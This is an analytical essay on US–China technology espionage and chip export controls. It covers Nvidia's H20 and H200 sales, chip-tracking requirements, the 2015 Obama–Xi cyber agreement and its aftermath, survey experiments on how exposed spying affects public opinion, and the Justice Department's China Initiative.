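Bloomberg reported on 12 August 2025 that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, and had warned most strongly against using it for government and national security work. In some notices, the authorities asked companies why they needed the H20 when they could buy Chinese chips, and whether they had found security problems in Nvidia's hardware. The question about security problems suggests that officials may not have had proof of a back door.

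Nvidia told suppliers to stop work on the H20 before the end of the month, and sales had shrunk to almost nothing by the autumn. In November 2025, Reuters reported that China had ordered new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed. The order also applied to chips from American companies that the CAC had not accused of anything.

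In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect its share as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said within days that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors.

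Beijing kept the H200 out for months before it began issuing import licences case by case in August 2026. ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company's American licence is understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* identifies the permitted location as Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

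Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). By early December 2026 the H20 had no market left and licensed H200 sales had stopped, although the US government still allowed them case by case. China had eased its guidance in August but kept its preference for domestic chips.

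### Security fear or industrial policy

China wanted its companies to use Chinese chips well before the summons. In September 2024, eight months before the Chip Security Act was introduced, Bloomberg reported that regulators were discouraging purchases of the H20 to help domestic makers such as Huawei and Cambricon. In August 2025 a social media account linked to the state broadcaster complained that the H20 was unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment. A worried government that suspected the chip had a shut-off would find it unacceptable however efficient it was.

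The two motives overlap because Chinese-made chips would both protect the country from a hidden shut-off and help its industry. Fear of an embargo is another strong motive. Washington blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, which showed that it could cut off supplies without any secret function in the chips.

Chinese companies' purchases suggest that they feared an embargo more than a shut-off. A buyer who expects an embargo should buy as many foreign chips as possible beforehand, but a stockpile is useless if the seller can switch it off. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, according to The Information, and others paid smugglers for stronger models. The Chinese government might have known or worried about more than the companies did.

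How China treats the H20s already in the country would be better evidence of whether the regulator believes they contain a shut-off. Nvidia had sold H20s there for over a year before the summons, and a regulator who believed this would want to find and isolate those chips, starting with any in power grids, banks and the armed forces. No general order to remove them is publicly known, although secret instructions may exist. It would also help to know what Nvidia submitted to the CAC and whether any answer could have led the regulator to approve the chip.

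Future purchases could provide further evidence of Beijing's motives. If it mainly fears back doors, it is likely to keep suspect chips out of sensitive work even when Chinese factories cannot meet demand, and to be more relaxed about chips from countries it trusts. If it mainly wants to build up its industry, it is likely to restrict all foreign chips and relax the limits whenever domestic supply runs short. So far the record fits industrial policy better. The state-funded data centres had to give up foreign chips in general, and in 2026 Beijing allowed in Nvidia's H200s after calling the company's H20 a risk. But the especially strong warnings about government work suggest some of the fear was sincere.

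American policy has similarly mixed motives. If advanced chips threaten national security, a 25% payment to the Treasury doesn't make them safer. So a Chinese official could fairly ask whether the controls were about security or bargaining.

### Location checks by the end of 2026

Nvidia introduced monitoring software, later called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Installation is optional, and the company published the code of the program that runs on customers' machines. The software can locate a chip but can't disable it, TechSpot reported. It works with the H20's generation of chips, but its cryptographic check of a chip's identity works only on the two newer generations, according to Converge Digest.

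On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require its chip-location software at "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States, so that they can prove the identity and location of their chips to American export inspectors. The tool already covered more than 100,000 processors, but Nvidia gave no date for the requirement to start. A Chinese article on the announcement, 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), warned readers not to mistake the software for a built-in satellite tracker or a remote shut-off. It distinguished between these more carefully than the CAC had sixteen months earlier.

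Even so, a service Nvidia introduced as optional became compulsory for some customers within a year. Someone in Beijing who dismissed the company's assurances in 2025 would feel vindicated, although the new requirement is not evidence of what was in the H20.

Congress was also close to acting. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that his was the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but had not yet passed this one. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), lawmakers told Reuters that the allegation about Huang and a suspected Chinese agent had improved the bills' chances. Yet in July, well before that allegation became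 public, congressional leaders were already moving to include the bills and Beijing was protesting, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

The Chip Security Act may not require anything new in the chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department a year to require a way of detecting diverted chips. The department could choose timed signals or just periodic inspections of data centres. Rehman objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

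The semiconductor industry's association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's own representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster offered the remark as reassurance that the law would work, but it is also close to what the CAC had attributed to its unnamed American experts.

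Another of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. If Congress passes both bills, location checks on the newest chips will mostly affect data centres outside China, including those in South-East Asia where Chinese companies rent computing power. Chinese officials who want to avoid American monitoring will have one more reason to move the work to China and run it on Chinese chips.

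## When exposure was followed by an agreement: the 2014 indictments and the 2015 deal

In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and the same day China suspended the two governments' working group on hacking. Sixteen months later Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would hack to steal business secrets for its own companies. The case did not involve AI, but it is evidence against the claim that exposed spying always hardens views.

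### The charges

The officers belonged to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property* (Morrison, 2019) recounts that in February 2013 the American security company Mandiant linked the unit to spying on 141 companies.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, the hacking ran from 2006 to 2014 and targeted the nuclear company Westinghouse, American subsidiaries of the solar panel maker SolarWorld, U.S. Steel, the metals companies Alcoa and Allegheny Technologies, and the United Steelworkers union. One officer allegedly stole pipe designs from Westinghouse while it was building four nuclear plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company about sharing technology. Another allegedly stole SolarWorld's production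 costs, its lawyers' confidential messages about a trade case, and emails in which the union's leaders discussed strategy.

Most of the business information would have helped a Chinese company win a negotiation or a lawsuit, and some of it, such as a union's plans in a trade dispute, would have been of little use to an army. The commercial purpose was therefore much plainer than in the AI cases. The alleged tie to the state was also stronger, with details unlike anything that came out at Ding's trial. The suspects were serving officers, and prosecutors said their unit had assigned one of them to write software for a state-owned company, including a "secret" database of intelligence on the steel industry.

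One of the 31 counts was for economic espionage and one was for theft of trade secrets. The rest concerned hacking and identity theft. American courts could not try the officers, who were in China, so no jury has weighed the evidence.

### China's answer

In *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2014), spokesman Qin Gang called the charges a fabrication. He said the Chinese government and military had never taken part in stealing trade secrets by hacking, and accused the United States of hacking Chinese government departments, companies and universities on a large scale. China also summoned the American ambassador, according to *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* (Tandon, 2014).

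The counter-accusation had some force, since newspapers had described the NSA's break-in at Huawei only two months earlier. American officials answered such complaints by accepting that all states spy for national security and objecting only to spying that helps companies compete. Beijing considered this distinction hypocritical. It suited the United States, whose companies led in many industries and had less to gain from stolen designs.

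In the summer of 2014, the indictments would have looked like a clear example of exposure hardening the two countries' views of each other. The agreement came sixteen months after the indictments, and less time than that has passed since any of the American accusations of 2026.

### The threat before Xi's visit

In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed the government to freeze the assets of foreign hackers and of companies that profited from their thefts. By late August American newspapers were reporting that his administration might use the order against Chinese companies within weeks. Xi was due in Washington in September for his first state visit, and Morrison notes that some analysts thought he would cancel if the sanctions came first.

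Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to Washington for four days of talks. Hackett (2015) reports in *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all* that the two sides reached "substantial agreement" on several points after an all-night meeting, and that American officials put the sanctions on hold to avoid spoiling Xi's visit. Obama maintained the threat of sanctions, and on 16 September he called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

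The Council on Foreign Relations' *Quick Reactions to the U.S.-China Cybersecurity Agreement* credits the threat of sanctions with bringing China into talks and keeping it there. The timing supports this, since Meng arrived within two weeks of the newspaper reports. The indictments, by contrast, had led China to break off talks. They may still have made the threat of sanctions easier to believe by showing that Washington could identify individual hackers and was willing to name them.

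### What the two governments promised

On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking. The promise covered trade secrets and other confidential business information, but only when the theft was meant to give companies a competitive advantage. The governments also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with hacking investigations and to hold high-level talks twice a year.

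The promise did not cover ordinary state spying, including thefts like one that American officials had discovered earlier that year. Hackers had taken the personal files of more than 20 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, which handles background checks on government staff. The officials suspected China, but James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said that one had to "kind of salute" the Chinese for it.

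Washington gave up very little. Obama said at the news conference that the US government did not hack for commercial gain, according to The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). China had always denied commercial theft, which probably made the promise easier, because Xi could agree to refrain from it without admitting to any. Qin's 2014 denial did not prevent a deal, though an American official could have taken it at the time as a sign that China would never negotiate honestly about hacking.

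Dmitri Alperovitch, whose company CrowdStrike tracks hackers, told reporters that China had distinguished economic espionage from national security espionage for the first time, according to PBS. Within two months, the G20 group of large economies adopted almost the same wording.

The agreement named no penalties. Obama kept the option of sanctions and said the question was whether actions would follow the words.

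### Counting the break-ins

The most detailed public evidence on compliance is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, the American security company that had bought Mandiant, reviewed 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese state interests. It found 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to May 2016, 182 of them in the United States.

According to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), FireEye counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, a drop of over 90%. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* gives a starting figure of 60 for February 2013.

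These monthly figures almost certainly count every intrusion still in progress, including those that began months before. Otherwise, February 2013 and April 2014 alone would account for half of the 262 break-ins over 40 months. The count could therefore fall because hackers broke in less often or because victims found them and threw them out. After so much publicity about Chinese hacking, many companies were probably looking harder for intruders.

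FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it. The company saw a further drop in the run-up to Xi's visit and suspected that China might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity.

The hacking continued after the deal. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan. In April and May 2016, three groups got into four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used in them, though FireEye did not see them take any data. Another group spent months inside an American technology company and collected files on navigation software.

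FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, mostly on its customers' networks. It also had a commercial interest in the result, because it listed public exposure as one likely cause of the decline, and Mandiant had published the best-known exposure.

### Why the hacking fell

American pressure is one explanation for the decline, which began just as prosecutors announced the indictments in May 2014. The order allowing sanctions came almost a year later, too late to have started it. Publicity alone seems to have achieved little, since FireEye's count was higher in April 2014 than when Mandiant exposed Unit 61398 fourteen months earlier. If American pressure did start the decline, the decision to prosecute was probably the reason.

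But Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and attacking corruption in them. Some military hackers may have been using state equipment to steal for companies on the side, and a leader who wanted an obedient army would have stopped that regardless of what Washington did. In June 2014 the party expelled Xu Caihou, until recently one of the army's two most senior generals, for taking bribes. A corrupt hacking unit would have had good reason to hack less that summer. China's new military cyber organisation, the Strategic Support Force, can't explain the start of the decline, because Xi created it only in December 2015.

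A third possibility is that Chinese hackers got better at hiding. Segal and Laskai suggest in *A New Old Threat* that Beijing may already have planned to move commercial spying from easily detected army units to more skilled hackers at the MSS. If so, China won diplomatic credit for a change it wanted anyway. Some hackers may also have turned to targets in other countries. According to Segal, the Russian company Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

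Better concealment probably does not explain the whole fall. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community*, published in February 2018, still put Chinese hacking at "volumes significantly lower" than before the agreement. American intelligence agencies can also miss intrusions, but they have sources that a security company lacks and no obvious reason to understate Chinese hacking.

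Pressure and reform could easily have worked together. If Xi already wanted tighter control of the army's hackers, the indictments gave him one more reason, and the agreement let him present the result as a concession. FireEye treated the agreement as one event among several years of changes, which seems right as an account of how the decline began. The agreement may still have helped keep the numbers low afterwards.

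### How American officials judged it by 2018

The agreement eased relations for a year or two. Segal wrote in 2016 that the dispute over hacking had become much less heated, and that Russia had replaced China in the headlines.

American officials were much less satisfied by late 2018. Rob Joyce of the NSA was asked that November whether China was violating the agreement and answered, "We think they are", according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*. He also said the number of attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015. Bloomberg quotes him as saying China's behaviour had worsened over the past year and was now "well beyond the bounds" of the deal.

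In December the Justice Department charged two men with hacking companies in at least a dozen countries in association with the MSS. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said that the hacking violated China's 2015 commitment and that China might not intend to keep its promises. He also said that more than 90% of the department's economic espionage cases over seven years involved China. That figure depends partly on which cases prosecutors chose to investigate, and the department had just launched the China Initiative to find more such cases.

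The evidence of a violation was reasonable but mixed. In February the intelligence agencies had said that most of the Chinese hacking they detected against private companies hit defence contractors or technology firms whose products support government and private networks. China could call that spying for national security. The December charges were harder to defend that way because the victims included mining, packaging and consumer electronics companies. Still, the hackers had got in through firms that manage other companies' computers, which could have given them access to many clients they did not particularly want.

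After 2015, commercial hacking also broke a promise Xi had made in public, which gave American officials a new reason to distrust China. But Segal and Laskai think the hacking may have resumed because relations had already worsened. The Trump administration had restricted Chinese investment and imposed tariffs, so Chinese leaders may have seen little to gain from keeping the deal. Burke (2021) suggests in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* that Xi may instead have seen the deal as a personal understanding with Obama that ended when Obama left office. If either explanation is right, the renewed hacking is weaker evidence of Beijing's intentions in 2015 than Rosenstein implied.

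### What made an agreement possible

The two governments could agree partly because they could separate commercial theft from spying for national security. Washington wanted to protect its companies without giving up its own spying, and a ban on commercial theft alone let it do both. Beijing could accept the ban because China could keep its security spying and may already have been curbing some of its other spying.

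Xi's visit set a deadline and left the decision to a leader who could give orders to both the army and the MSS. Because of the visit, sanctions would also have embarrassed him at home and abroad.

The threat worked because China could still avoid the punishment. By contrast, the State Department imposed its October 2026 sanctions on Ding's company and its investors before China objected, and is not known to have offered to lift them in return for anything. Sanctions already in force can also be used to bargain, but only if the other side believes they will end when it complies.

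One case cannot show which of these conditions an agreement needs. China soon made similar promises to Britain, Canada and Australia without a comparable public threat of sanctions, but it had already agreed to the principle with Washington. The American and Chinese governments still had high-level contact in 2026, including meetings between their leaders and talks about AI, but it is much less clear that they could agree on which spying to ban.

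### Drawing the line for AI companies

Nobody precisely defined the line between commercial and security spying in 2015. eWeek's *U.S.-China Cyber-security Agreement Lacks Teeth, Has Holes* objected that any country could claim to be spying for national security. Burke points out that many new technologies have both civilian and military uses, so Chinese leaders may have regarded stealing them as security spying, which the agreement allowed. Similarly, FireEye could not tell why the hackers wanted the stolen navigation files without seeing how someone eventually used them.

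The problem is worse for AI because the same model weights can answer customers' questions, write software and search a foreign network for flaws, while a union's emails about a trade dispute are useful mainly to its opponents. A government that stole model weights could truthfully say that its army wanted them, even if its companies wanted them too.

American policy strengthens that defence. Washington justifies its chip controls on military grounds, and officials describe AI as a race that matters to national security. If they are right, then spying on OpenAI or Anthropic looks like the kind of espionage the United States has always considered acceptable. American officials could reply that a technology's military value does not entitle a foreign company to a stolen copy. That is a good answer if a spy agency gives the weights to a company to sell, but not if it gives them to the army.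 Burke notes that the first Trump administration had already blurred the distinction between commercial and national security spying by treating economic security as part of national security.

Even if both governments still accepted the 2015 wording, it would cover few of the recent cases.

| Case | Would the 2015 promise cover it? |
|---|---|
| Ding's copying at Google | No. An employee copied the files, and the trial produced no evidence that a government backed him |
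| Phishing of OpenAI staff | Only if a government backed it to help companies compete |
| False invitations to AI policy experts | Probably not. Spying on policy is ordinary state espionage |
| Distillation by Chinese companies | Doubtful. The answers were on sale, and US agencies alleged only that Beijing probably knew |
| Alleged NSA hacking of China's time centre | No, unless it was meant to help American companies |

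A government can also know about distillation without knowingly supporting it. At the 2015 news conference, Obama asked for more than the written promise. He accepted that Xi could not answer for 1.3 billion people but hoped China would act against private hackers when it learned of them. A new agreement could turn that hope into a duty to investigate, though Beijing would first have to accept that distillation is wrong.

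Identifying the hackers would not settle whether an operation served economic or foreign intelligence aims. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions*, prosecutors accused a single group of serving both for China's Ministry of State Security (MSS).

Governments could instead ban the transfer of stolen AI secrets to companies, whatever the original reason for the theft. A laboratory might recognise its own weights in a rival's product, so the other side could catch some violations. Stolen training methods would be much harder to detect, because they leave few traces and a competitor might have discovered them independently. Armed forces also buy AI from private companies, so a government might be unable to use a stolen model for defence without first giving it to a company.

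A ban on sabotage would avoid the commercial question. Each side would promise not to corrupt the other's models or disable its data centres, but would remain free to spy. This might ease some of the fears behind the security dilemma, but neither side could easily check that the other was complying because, as Buchanan argued, the same access can be used for both spying and sabotage. The ban would also do nothing about the theft of American technology, Washington's main complaint.

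## Does exposure cause the hardening? Experiments and rival explanations

An agreement followed the 2014 indictments, while sanctions followed Ding's conviction, so the order of events cannot show the effect of exposure alone. Experiments can better isolate that effect because researchers randomly assign people to read about a spy or about something else. Most published experiments test ordinary Americans, and few concern spying on companies.

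### Reading about spies

The Diplomat's *Collateral Damage* (2025) describes the closest match, three experiments on about 2,000 Americans. Participants read several short passages about world events. The researchers randomly assigned the topic of the last passage, which was Chinese espionage in the United States, the two countries' economic rivalry, or Beijing's regulation of religion. Participants then rated 18 fictitious US-born job applicants of various ethnic backgrounds.

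People who had read about espionage rated Chinese American applicants as less friendly and trustworthy when the job was in marketing or in IT for a government contractor, but not when it was teaching history. Reading about China's domestic policies did not change the ratings, so bad news about China was not enough to cause the bias. The researchers call the bias limited in size and scope. Still, the applicants were Americans with no link to Beijing, and the espionage passage lowered the ratings of Russian Americans too.

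Andrew Francis-Tan, an economist who presented what appear to be the same experiments at NYU Shanghai, thought the results looked more like statistical discrimination than racial prejudice. Statistical discrimination means judging a person by beliefs about their group. It would explain why the history job made a difference, since a history teacher has few secrets to pass on. It is still poor reasoning when spies are rare. The readers made much the same leap as the commentators who shifted from discussing a Saudi engineer at OpenAI to discussing the industry's Chinese staff.

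Other experiments measure views on foreign policy but use broader stories about China as a threat. In *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home*, Americans who saw such stories became more supportive of hawkish policy and more resentful of Asian Americans, especially if they were Republicans. It made no difference whether China was threatening the United States or another country. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* found that messages about a Chinese threat shifted Democrats' and Republicans' foreign policy views in parallel, regardless of who delivered the messages. Exposed spying may therefore harden opinion only because it makes China look dangerous, in which case a story about Chinese warships might have the same effect.

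Experiments on hacking usually ask about retaliation. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans favour answering a cyberattack in kind but will go further as the imagined damage and deaths increase. Respondents also wanted a harsher response if a state agency or a terrorist group was responsible. Hedgecock and Sukin, in *Responding to Uncertainty*, found high support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack. Support in their experiment depended most on how certain the attribution was and how soon it came.

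Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a survey of 2,025 people that also examined attribution. A typical question described one attack that intelligence agencies were 70% sure came from China and another they were 40% sure came from Britain, then asked whether to retaliate and against whom. These studies disagree about how much the damage matters, but they all treat the culprit's identity as important, and the first two found that it was. So a headline that calls "China-based" hackers "China-backed" could make readers want a harsher response.

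Many of these imaginary attacks break things or kill people, whereas stealing a company's files does neither. The SolarWinds hack of 2020, in which Russian intelligence got into American federal agencies through a tampered software update, is a better guide because it was real and mainly espionage. A survey in The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* found the public highly sceptical of retaliation. Smeltz and Helm's *SolarWinds Hack* found that Americans preferred sanctions to a retaliatory cyberattack. Washington has responded to the theft of AI secrets in roughly that way.

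The evidence from China is thinner. In *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, Steinberg and Tan (2023) ran three experiments there between 2019 and 2021 on reactions to American trade barriers. They argue that such barriers reduce support for free trade in general, not only for trade with the country that imposed them. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel experiments in China and the United States for a 2024 article on the security dilemma. They found that both publics reason in ways that make the dilemma worse, and that asking people to take the other side's perspective can backfire. Neither study shows how a Chinese reader's response to an NSA operation compares with an American's response to a Chinese one.

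A survey also lasts only a few minutes, and no one reacts to the respondents' answers. *Wargames as Data* (2023) lists both among the method's weaknesses for studying cyber conflict. A rating that someone gives just after reading a paragraph can show alarm, but not a change in outlook that lasts for years.

Public alarm can still affect policy. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes experiments by Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, because they feared the political consequences of defying voters. But few American voters can have had an opinion about MiraclePlus when the State Department sanctioned it, and in cases like that the officials' own judgement matters more.

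### How leaders and intelligence agencies judge intent

Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist, examined that judgement in her book *Knowing the Adversary* and in a 2013 article, *In the Eye of the Beholder*. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how British officials assessed Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations assessed the Soviet Union.

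Yarhi-Milo tested two standard theories of how governments judge each other's intentions. One is that they look for sacrifices that a state with bad intentions would be unlikely to make, such as withdrawing from a foreign war. The other is that they infer intentions from weapons. Neither theory described the leaders well. They relied heavily on vivid impressions, especially from private meetings with the other side's leaders, and gave most weight to actions that fitted what they already believed. The intelligence agencies mostly counted weapons and drew conclusions from the totals.

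Neville Chamberlain trusted his own reading of Hitler even after intelligence reports in the winter of 1938–39 suggested that Germany might attack the West. He changed his mind in March 1939, when Germany invaded Czechoslovakia. Yarhi-Milo thinks the invasion affected him so strongly partly because Hitler had broken promises made to him in person. Private meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped persuade Ronald Reagan that Soviet intentions were less hostile than he had thought. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, never revised his view that the Soviet Union was expansionist, even when it made sacrifices to reassure the West.

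These cases concern armies and invasions, so applying them to spies takes some guesswork. But a president will probably remember a vivid detail from a spy case, such as a recorder wrapped in toilet paper, for longer than estimates of computing power or a table of chip shipments. Personal impressions can also protect a suspect. Donald Trump already valued Jensen Huang as an ally when his advisers warned him about Alice Huang, and he played the warnings down.

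Yarhi-Milo's findings also suggest that a broken promise may do more harm than a theft. American anger in 2018 over China's apparent breach of the 2015 agreement resembles Chamberlain's, although Xi had made his promise to Obama, who had since left office. An agency that judges intentions by counting capabilities should give less weight to a single theft than to how many advanced chips China has.

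The invented example of the two analysts assumed that people revise their estimates consistently when new evidence arrives, but Weinberger hardly seems to have revised his at all. If many officials are like him, a single exposure may change very little in government, except to give people who were already suspicious evidence to cite.

### Why governments publish or keep quiet

Governments often know about a rival's operation and say nothing. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew combat missions against American aircraft. According to Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018), American officials knew this and kept it from the public, partly because they feared pressure for a wider war. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), Carson and Allison Carnegie stress a more ordinary reason for silence, which is that disclosing evidence can reveal how a government obtained it and allow the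 rival to cut off the source.

If governments hide some operations to avoid a confrontation, the ones they expose will tend to come from times when they want a confrontation or at least don't fear one. An earlier decision to be tough may then cause both the exposure and the sanctions that follow. Counting how often sanctions follow exposures would overstate the effect of exposure.

Public attribution can itself cause trouble. Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022), researchers from both countries, judged that relations were suffering increasingly because Americans and Chinese understand public attribution differently. Mistakes make this worse. In August 2026 the US Justice Department announced that the victims of Chinese hackers included the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA. Two days later, according to *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* (Stanciuc,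 2026), it changed "victims" to "targets" and made clear that the hackers had breached only some of them. This was probably the same hacking that the FBI had blamed on a private Chinese company, so the early reports of government-wide break-ins need the same correction.

Leaks partly avoid this problem because the government does not choose their timing. After Edward Snowden's leaks, China dropped some American products from its government purchasing lists, which suggests that exposure can matter even when it comes from a citizen of the accused country. The leaks about Alice Huang drew a reaction from Congress but are not known to have influenced the president. The leak about OpenAI's 2023 breach, which nobody had blamed on a foreign state, led to no known government measure.

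### The China Initiative

The China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018, shows how much the number of cases can depend on how hard investigators look. Then-FBI director Christopher Wray said in 2020 that the bureau had about 1,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal American technology. In April 2021 he told Congress that about 2,000 open cases led back to the Chinese government, a rise of 1,300% in a few years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021).

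A rise of 1,300% is a fourteenfold increase, so the FBI must have started from about 140 cases. Chinese theft is very unlikely to have grown that much in those years. The intelligence agencies had said in early 2018 that Chinese hacking was well below its level before the 2015 agreement, and even if it then recovered, most of the rise in cases must have come from extra effort by the FBI. Wray could reply that the FBI was finding theft it had previously missed, which may well be true, but that theft would then have begun before the alarm about it.

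Yang (2026), in *Testimony of John C. Yang*, told a House committee that in 2020 the Justice Department's head of national security directed all 94 US attorneys' districts to bring cases of Chinese espionage or economic theft. Yang, who runs the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, saw no apparent basis for expecting such crimes in every district, though he accepted that Chinese economic espionage is a real problem.

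The results were mixed. *MIT Technology Review* identified 77 cases by late 2021, and only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers both economic espionage and ordinary theft of trade secrets. Of 148 people charged, 40 had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. Many of the others were in China or elsewhere out of reach, so the low number of convictions does not mean the rest were innocent.

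Some convictions were for clear economic espionage, as Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) notes, but others were for what looked like minor administrative offences. Several cases against academics concerned their paperwork. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to the FBI about his Chinese ties and leaving income from a Chinese university off his tax returns. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped all the charges a year later.

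Andrew Kim, a lawyer, studied Economic Espionage Act cases from 1996 to 2020 for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans. He found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged and significantly less likely to be convicted, according to MIT Technology Review. Prosecutors accused just under half of all defendants of stealing secrets to benefit China. Officials usually cited a much higher share because they chose a narrower category of cases, in which China looked worst. Rosenstein's figure of more than 90%, for instance, covered only economic espionage, while Kim also counted ordinary trade-secret theft.

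Kim's study also found that the Justice Department was more likely to announce charges in a press release when the defendant was Asian American, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Study finds anti-Asian bias in economic espionage cases* (2021). People who followed these cases in the news would therefore have seen a larger share of Asian defendants than appeared in court. This bias in exposure would exist even if every charge were true.

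According to the Brennan Center, the Biden administration ended the programme in February 2022 after a review concluded that it had fuelled a "harmful perception" of bias and stifled research. Lance Gooden, a Republican congressman who wants to revive it, stresses that the same review found no case in which prosecutors had acted with bias. *House Pushes to Resurrect China Initiative* (McKenzie, 2024) reports his explanation for the many Chinese defendants, which is that China prefers to recruit people of Chinese origin. Such a preference is plausible and would produce more Chinese defendants, but it would not explain why the cases against them failed more often.

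Some lawyers think the campaign has resumed without the name. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now in private practice, told a panel in June 2026 that he was seeing a "large uptick" in investigations of researchers with links to China, most of which had not led to charges (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). Fisher sees the people who need a lawyer, so his impression may exaggerate the trend.

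His remarks reached China within days. On 1 July the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily presented them, along with recent arrests of Chinese researchers, as proof that the United States was bullying Chinese scientists out of anxiety about China's rise. It called American talk of national security a fig leaf for declining dominance. The article quoted several American critics of the China Initiative and mentioned none of its successful espionage prosecutions. American investigators may have seen the arrests as ordinary protection against smuggling and theft, but the article showed them to Chinese readers as evidence of hostility.

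### Fear among Chinese-American scientists

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, just as the China Initiative was ending. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2023. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them, mostly because they feared legal trouble over mistakes on forms.

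These figures are probably too high for Chinese-American scientists as a whole. The survey used a convenience sample, and the researchers warn that frightened people may have been more likely to answer. They ran it for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest. The respondents also had other reasons for fear. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67% cited government investigations and 65% cited anti-Asian hate and violence, which had increased during the pandemic. Yet 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

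Thinking about leaving is also very different from leaving. Xie and colleagues traced the affiliations on more than 2.3 million papers to estimate how many scientists had returned to China. By 2018, the yearly number of junior scientists returning was four to five times the 2005–2010 level. It then rose faster in most fields, reaching five to six times that level by 2021. The China Initiative may have sped up the trend but did not start it, and the number who returned remained very small compared with the number who stayed.

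Song-Chun Zhu, who directed an AI research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced in 2019 that he would return to China. He now heads the Institute for Artificial Intelligence at Peking University. A widely shared Chinese article thanked Trump and the China Initiative for sending him home, though he may have left for different reasons.

### If the accusations are accurate

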